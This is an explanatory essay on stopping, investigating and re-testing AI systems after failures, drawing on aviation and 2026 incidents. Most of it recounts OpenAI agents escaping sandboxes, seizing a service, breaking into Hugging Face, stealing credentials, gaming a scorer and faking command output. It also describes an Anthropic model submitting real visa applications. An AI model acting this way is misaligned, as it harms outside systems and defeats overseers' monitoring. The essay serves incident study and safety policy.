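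People have less time for any of this with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent can do more damage while they decide whether to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for the company's own training and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

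This default is sensible, because work stops while doubts are unresolved. The FAA did the opposite in 2018, when it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. But the two half-hours can add up to an hour, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. OpenAI's monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives a competitor in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

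OpenAI planned monitors for customers' use of Astra, its new flagship model, that would automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A ChatGPT user may then review the action and let it continue, but a task running through the API just stops. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Other researchers have tried to make agents' actions reversible. In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang, Fang and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to check an action's result than to judge the action beforehand. They proposed giving agents an undo function and limiting the possible damage from actions that cannot be undone. In *STRATUS* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that repair cloud services. If an attempted repair makes the service worse, their system undoes it before trying another.

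These designs depend on preparation by the system's owner, so an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has no undo function there. After the breaches that Anthropic found in 2026, the company whose user account Claude Opus 4.7 apparently deleted could restore it from a backup, if it had one, but nobody could undo the reading of private information. Removing Mythos 5's malicious software from the public library prevented further downloads but did not clean the systems that had already run it.

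Only the owners can do most of these repairs, and they have to know about the breach first. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even if OpenAI had stopped all of those agents at once, each organisation would still need to check what had changed on its own machines.

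### The pauses of 2026

The closest thing in AI to the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX is a series of much shorter pauses in 2026, which the companies imposed on themselves.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk environments | About five weeks for the tests, several weeks for most of the training | New rules for testers, and better monitoring or a manual review of training environments |
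| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repairs to weaknesses that its own agents had found |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | None reported |
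| Anthropic, from November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Agents may use real tools during this stage, so a model can cause harm before its training is finished.

OpenAI's summer pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

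Anthropic had a similar problem but at first appeared to reach a different conclusion. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some work too. It had stopped outside hacking tests, briefly stopped in-house ones, and suspended higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but Anthropic kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand or install an updated monitor. These pauses were much narrower than grounding a whole type of aircraft.

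In September, OpenAI paused frontier model training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company moved its training and tests into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped their sandboxes (the closed-off spaces where they run), moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found, improved its systems for shutting models down, and resumed training on 1 October.

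Testing a system with an attack of this kind is far more informative than a promise to be careful. However, OpenAI reported only that it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. There could still be a difficult way, or one that the monitors would detect too late.

Outsiders had little chance to check, because OpenAI resumed on 23 October and announced it only 22 days later. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

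OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No customer depended on the model yet, and no outsider had a copy. Both facts make holding a model back much easier than withdrawing it after release.

Anthropic once tried to settle such decisions in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the policy's new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

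Anthropic's reason is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the exception applies in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by stopping and so most needs a rule. The error budget that limits web releases has no exception for competition.

Anthropic has still paused since then. On 30 November, less than two weeks after listing on the stock market, it announced that it had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic used the time to put more staff on safety and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release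 of new frontier models, and Amodei said that the setbacks had led to "costly delays".

So the company is willing to stop even when that puts it at some disadvantage, but nobody outside it can require it to. In each of these cases the developer decided when to stop, what to include and when it had done enough to resume. Amodei himself wants more than this. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

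The pauses also left most released models in use. Grounding takes the aircraft type that failed out of service, while these companies mainly held back work on later models. Holding back that work made sense for the breaches of 2026, many of which happened during tests and training, but it would not have helped with the flattery in GPT-4o, which people were already using.

### Questions about a company's ability to stop

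Anyone judging a developer's promise to correct its mistakes can ask what it would do tomorrow morning if its newest model proved dangerous.

Replacing a faulty model with an earlier version solves the problem only if the earlier version is safe. OpenAI had a safe one in April 2025. But Anthropic's breaches involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so replacing the newest of these with one of the others would have brought back a model that had also broken into someone else's system. A developer should therefore test the old version for the same fault before relying on it.

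Someone must also have the authority to order a stop at any hour, even when stopping would delay a valuable product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on responding to critical incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk, which is a reasonable start. The company should also be able to name the people on duty and say whether they need permission from anyone whose bonus depends on the release.

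A company that rehearses stopping its AI agents can give the date of its last drill and how long the last agent took to stop after the order. A drill with a harmless task would probably have exposed, within minutes, the configuration mistake that kept the early Opus 4.6 from abandoning its test. Knight Capital's staff improvised a rollback during live trading and increased the firm's losses.

Before release, the developer can also plan for harm that stopping the system would not undo. It can list the harms the system could plausibly cause and note who could repair each one, how, and how long that would take. Restoring a deleted database from a backup may take an afternoon. For stolen medical records or published model weights, the developer will have no repair to list, even if it can roll the system back faster.

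## Finding the cause of an AI failure and passing on the lesson

Stopping an AI system gives its developer time to find out why it failed. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI shut down an internal service that its AI agents had taken over. It repaired the service and resumed the agents' hacking tests two days later. Four days after that, agents in the new tests began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about but did not yet understand why its agents kept looking for weaknesses.

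### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI traced these events in a technical report published on 26 August. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared a service that supplied software packages, and they could leave files on it. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for someone to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the agents gradually came to use the service as a message board.

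Agents also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this access and saw an agent using the message board. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. They saw that the agents had improvised a message board and were using the service to move around the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

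Unlike the controllers who had warned about the Potomac helicopter route, the staff who received OpenAI's alert could get the run stopped. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would have required them to pause it, because they could not have shown that the alarm was false.

The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its stored data and cancelled the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, told the software's maker about the weakness that day, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The incident-response leaders did not yet know how important the message board was.

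Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they started a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

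On 19 July a monitor alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began and 56 days after its staff first noticed the message board.

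### What the models had already learned

OpenAI had trained some of the agents behind the new message board during the weeks the old one existed. Rebuilding the service removed the old notes but did not change those models' weights, so habits learned from the old board could remain. Aviation has no close equivalent, because a faulty cargo door stops affecting how an aircraft works once a mechanic replaces it.

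Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to make a post show a particular time but had no tool for setting it. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

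OpenAI then searched old transcripts from one of the training runs that had produced the research model mainly responsible for the attack. Agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as common, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, had increased sharply.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that training contributed. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it might have found more forbidden routes even without the mistaken rewards. A direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without the faulty tasks and compare the two, but this would be very expensive for a frontier model.

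On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the service, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to remove the stored keys and code and deal with the trained models, as well as repair the original weakness. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down one more version.

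### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, it supplied more, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

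They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, so the research model's training cannot be the whole explanation.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tests, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by forbidden means. They were trying to evade this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

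OpenAI instead described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Both accounts may be partly right, since hundreds of agents took part, but they call for different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, keeping the answers out of reach would help. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, OpenAI also has to ask whether similar agents would try to deceive the monitors it uses to detect failures.

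The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a command appear to produce a false result. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different runs or logs, but this is unclear from the published reports. The team could not address the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own.

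OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed seven questions with the team. The investigation did not cover the signs in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The team could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

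The most important omission was the human decisions. The inquiry into the Potomac collision looked beyond the pilots and found that the FAA had played a part. No outsider has published a comparable examination of OpenAI's decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume tests on 7 July.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The team stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also admitted worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The team stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this worry.

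### Why a trained model is harder to explain than a broken part

Engineers could trace the Comet crashes to a crack in the cabin that anyone could examine. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so engineers can't trace a failure to a defect in any single one.

Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point, but it may behave differently because its output is partly random. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of runs, and researchers remove one suspected cause. Even if what they removed had nothing to do with the failure, there would still be about a 36 percent chance that the next 20 runs were all clean. The message board is harder to reproduce because each agent was responding to hundreds of others, and rerunning one alone would not recreate the group.

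A model's written reasoning helps, but it isn't a reliable account of why the model acted. Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of its own incidents after relying too heavily on what its models had written. Agents in the OpenAI tests often wrote about deceiving the scorer, which is stronger evidence because they then tried to do it. A model's statement that it thought everything was a simulation is weaker evidence, since it could be an excuse.

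There can also be too much text for investigators to read. Wijk and colleagues could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and summarised one malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The team saw no deliberate deception by the agents but could not rule it out.

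Commercial AI models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

Even with perfect records, investigators would probably find several causes. OpenAI named three: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

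That is a strong association, but an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly among them, more than 4,000 agents would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 used the board.

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This suggests that OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm without retraining the models. But a model that behaves well only with the right instructions is still dangerous whenever somebody leaves them out, as OpenAI did in these tests. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar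 incidents.

### What the law requires companies to report

A developer can pass on a lesson by reporting it to a government, telling other developers directly, or publishing it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes formal reports to officials from the ongoing sharing of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Most legal deadlines apply only to the formal reports.

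| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's deception of its developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
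| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The code allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and state officials said it did not reach the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

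OpenAI announced the incident the day after linking it to its agents, sooner than any of these deadlines required. The rules would have made more difference if they had covered the earlier near misses. If the deadlines had been counted from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the service, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July and the European five days on 10 July, the day before the break-in began. California's 15 days would have ended on 20 July, a week after the break-in was over.

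A report to officials would not have stopped the agents by itself, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain the message board to a person outside the team, and might have realized that the repair had not dealt with the board.

Some developers also exchange information privately. An agreement that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lets companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body behind the agreement, argues that managing these risks depends on promptly telling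 the people who can act.

### The American practices of October 2026

In July 2025, experts still had no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An agent that obeys a hostile instruction hidden in a web page has not caused a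 control incident, because somebody instructed the action.

A control incident does not need an outside victim, so OpenAI's discovery of 5 July would probably have qualified. It does not have to involve hacking either. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them.

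Several of the practices address problems investigators had in the Hugging Face case. The agencies advise developers to keep the model's weights, intermediate versions, and logs that agents cannot alter, including records of actions the system refused. They also advise having people verify the key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them. By that standard, using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack involving the same model was a weakness, although the investigators had finished before the agencies published their advice.

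The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means repairing the damage without strengthening the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model only when a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

All ten practices are voluntary. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give them weight in lawsuits. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to incidents, but that the plan sets no deadlines. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, however, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

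### Proposals for stronger investigations

GovAI makes seven recommendations for reporting laws, and the Hugging Face case illustrates the need for each of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI would have had to report the takeover it found on 5 July |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Everything happened during training or tests |
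| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided whether to invite outsiders and what they could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Most of the transcripts given to METR and Redwood lacked some activity |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Several state attorneys general were soon seeking OpenAI's documents |
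| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but the outside investigation did not cover it |

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create an investigative agency modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government body has both the mandate and the expertise to examine such an incident. The new agency would work with outside experts such as METR. It could also demand documents and testimony, so it could ask about the decision of 27 June without OpenAI's consent.

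### Liability, secrecy and speed

A candid report can expose its author to a lawsuit. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and when engineers knew about it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Companies have reason to worry. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and others asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

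The usual reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests including one in regulation. A broad one could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting promptly. The protection for pilots who report their mistakes is narrower, since it excludes accidents and crimes. Under a similarly narrow rule, OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its own service without penalty, and Hugging Face would have kept its right to claim compensation for the later break-in.

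Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting certain confidential information by law while still letting investigators publish their conclusions. NASA removes pilots' names from reports, but removing a company's name would help less. There are many thousands of pilots, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one made the report.

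Publishing exactly how agents escaped could help attackers, and the logs may contain passwords and private conversations. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop recognized this conflict between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive data. Giving different people different details would partly resolve it. The software's maker needs to know the exact weakness, which OpenAI reported to it on 6 July. Other developers mostly needed to know that agents were using shared services to communicate, and OpenAI could have told them that without explaining how.

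Developers may also fear that several agencies will investigate them at once, or that an investigation will extend far beyond the incident. Arnold and Llerena propose clear triggers for opening an investigation, limits on what it can cover, and a single agency with priority over the others.

A government investigation could still be slow. The NTSB took a year to determine the cause of the Potomac collision, while METR and Redwood published within five weeks of starting. After a year, a developer may have replaced the model and much of the software around it. An AI investigation board would therefore need to issue early findings and urgent recommendations, as the NTSB did.

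### A checklist for judging an investigation

These questions apply to any published account of a serious AI failure:

- Did anyone independent choose the questions? An outside team can be honest and skilled and still miss the main cause if the developer decides what it may examine. Its questions should include what staff knew and why they let the system continue.
- Does the original evidence survive? The developer should have kept the model, its earlier versions and complete records in a place the agents could not reach. A summary written by the developer, or by the model under investigation, is not a substitute.
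- Did investigators test the cause? They should have changed one suspected cause at a time, repeated the runs often enough to rule out luck, and reported the results that did not fit. If they could not run the model, their explanation is still a hypothesis.
- When did competitors receive the lesson, and what did they change? OpenAI's first announcement was enough to start Anthropic searching its own records. The full report came more than a month later, so a developer should send a short warning before it can explain everything.

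## Showing that a fix works before the next release

OpenAI repaired its software service before resuming its agents' hacking tests in July 2026, but it had not shown that the agents would now stay out of other systems. The most direct way to show that a fix works is to run the corrected system many times without a failure. The number of clean runs needed depends on how rare the developer claims the failure is.

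### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A low failure rate makes a clean record likely, and a high one makes it unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

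(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials.

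| Claim to be shown | Clean trials needed | How long that could take |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 10 million chats | 30 million chats | About 43 minutes, if a billion users have one chat a day each |
| Less than one failure in 10,000 long agent runs | 30,000 runs | Ten days, if each run lasts eight hours and 1,000 agents work at once |
| Less than one failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 31 years of flying by all the world's airlines, if an average flight lasts two and a half hours |

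The 43 minutes are enough only if the company notices every failure immediately. If it learns of only one failure in 100, it needs 3 billion chats without a known failure. Those chats take three days, and reports take further time to arrive. Even with ChatGPT's many users, OpenAI needed about three days to recognise that GPT-4o was flattering users in 2025.

For agents, 30,000 runs are affordable but may not be enough. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would have a 28 percent chance of seeing no breach in 30,000 runs.

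A single failure raises the number of runs the developer needs to support the same claim of one in 10,000 to about 47,000. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the system is new, so a strict count of runs starts again from zero.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Repeating 300 tasks 100 times each gives 30,000 runs but may reveal little about tasks outside those 300. Agents that can communicate are not independent either, because one agent's discovery can make hundreds fail together, as happened on OpenAI's message board. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and get a more cautious limit on the failure rate.

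### Failure rates too low to test

American rules require an airliner's systems to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

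Repairing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If it kept improving at that rate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described a military-style command and control program whose reliability improved less than fourfold while its total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity.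 In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to make the software worse as better.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system with a clean record will keep running without failure. If an assessor starts with no other knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. More generally, after n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is n/(n + m). This is discouraging for a widely used product. Suppose a developer makes 30,000 clean test runs and its customers then make a million runs in the first week. The chance that none of the customers' runs fails is 30,000/1,030,000, or about 3 percent.

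Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty at much less extreme failure rates. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, compared self-driving cars with human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

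Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring the rate of those crashes to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need other methods alongside test driving, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

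Their calculation assumes that driving is the only evidence and that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini stressed both points when he defended the result in an email discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company that updates its driving software every month therefore has to decide how many of last month's miles still count as evidence.

Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli themselves accepted a narrow exception. If a system has to respond only once a month and engineers can test each response in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes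 16 days.

AI developers can speed up the testing of a fix to some extent, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and simulate in minutes what would take a user days. But they still have to check whether each result is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

### What aviation uses instead

Airliners fly even though nobody has tested their software enough to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software even though it had certified the aircraft. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical limit on errors because methods of estimating them "do not yield results in which confidence can be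 placed" at the level required. The guidelines instead prescribe good engineering practice and thorough documentation.

Standards in other industries differ on statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, highly recommends it for the most critical software but also says that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

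Aviation makes up for the missing number partly by changing designs slowly. If a new aircraft keeps most of a trusted design, the old one's flights are good evidence about the unchanged parts. Engineers can then concentrate on the changes and how they affect everything else. The 737 MAX shows the limits of this approach, since MCAS was a small addition to a design with decades of service.

Engineers also analyse failures before they happen. They ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, and redesign the parts whose failure would be catastrophic. Engineers who do this competently should question a system that can push an aircraft's nose down based on one sensor. This analysis does not produce a failure rate, and it covers only the failures that the engineers think of.

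With redundancy, engineers can make a convincing estimate of how often a system will fail, but only for some faults. Suppose each of three computers has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down during an operation, and the system fails only if at least two break down together. If they break down independently, the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Engineers can measure how often each computer breaks down and calculate the system's failure rate from that, without testing the whole system for a trillion operations.

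Redundancy works well for worn-out parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but not for programming mistakes, because three computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Having separate teams write the program helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million test inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone.

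An AI developer that uses one model to check another has the same problem. Anthropic's transcript monitor and Mythos 5 both wrongly treated everything as simulated, so multiplying their separate error rates would have badly understated the risk.

Another solution is to avoid needing extremely reliable software. Under British guidance for nuclear power stations, drafted in 1991, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A station that had to be safer than that also needed a separate protection system.

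The AI equivalent is containment. If a model tries to leave its test environment in one run in 1,000, and the environment has a usable hole one time in 1,000, the chance of an escape is one in a million, provided the two are unrelated. That condition may not hold for agents that search for holes, as OpenAI's did for days at a time and ordinary software does not. The developer therefore has to test the containment with agents that are trying to get out, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

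### A new model every few weeks

Aircraft makers can collect evidence about one design for decades, but the leading AI model usually loses its lead within a few months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led it for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

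Much of that turnover comes from companies overtaking one another. OpenAI's release dates, which Epoch AI lists, show how often a single company replaces its own models.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
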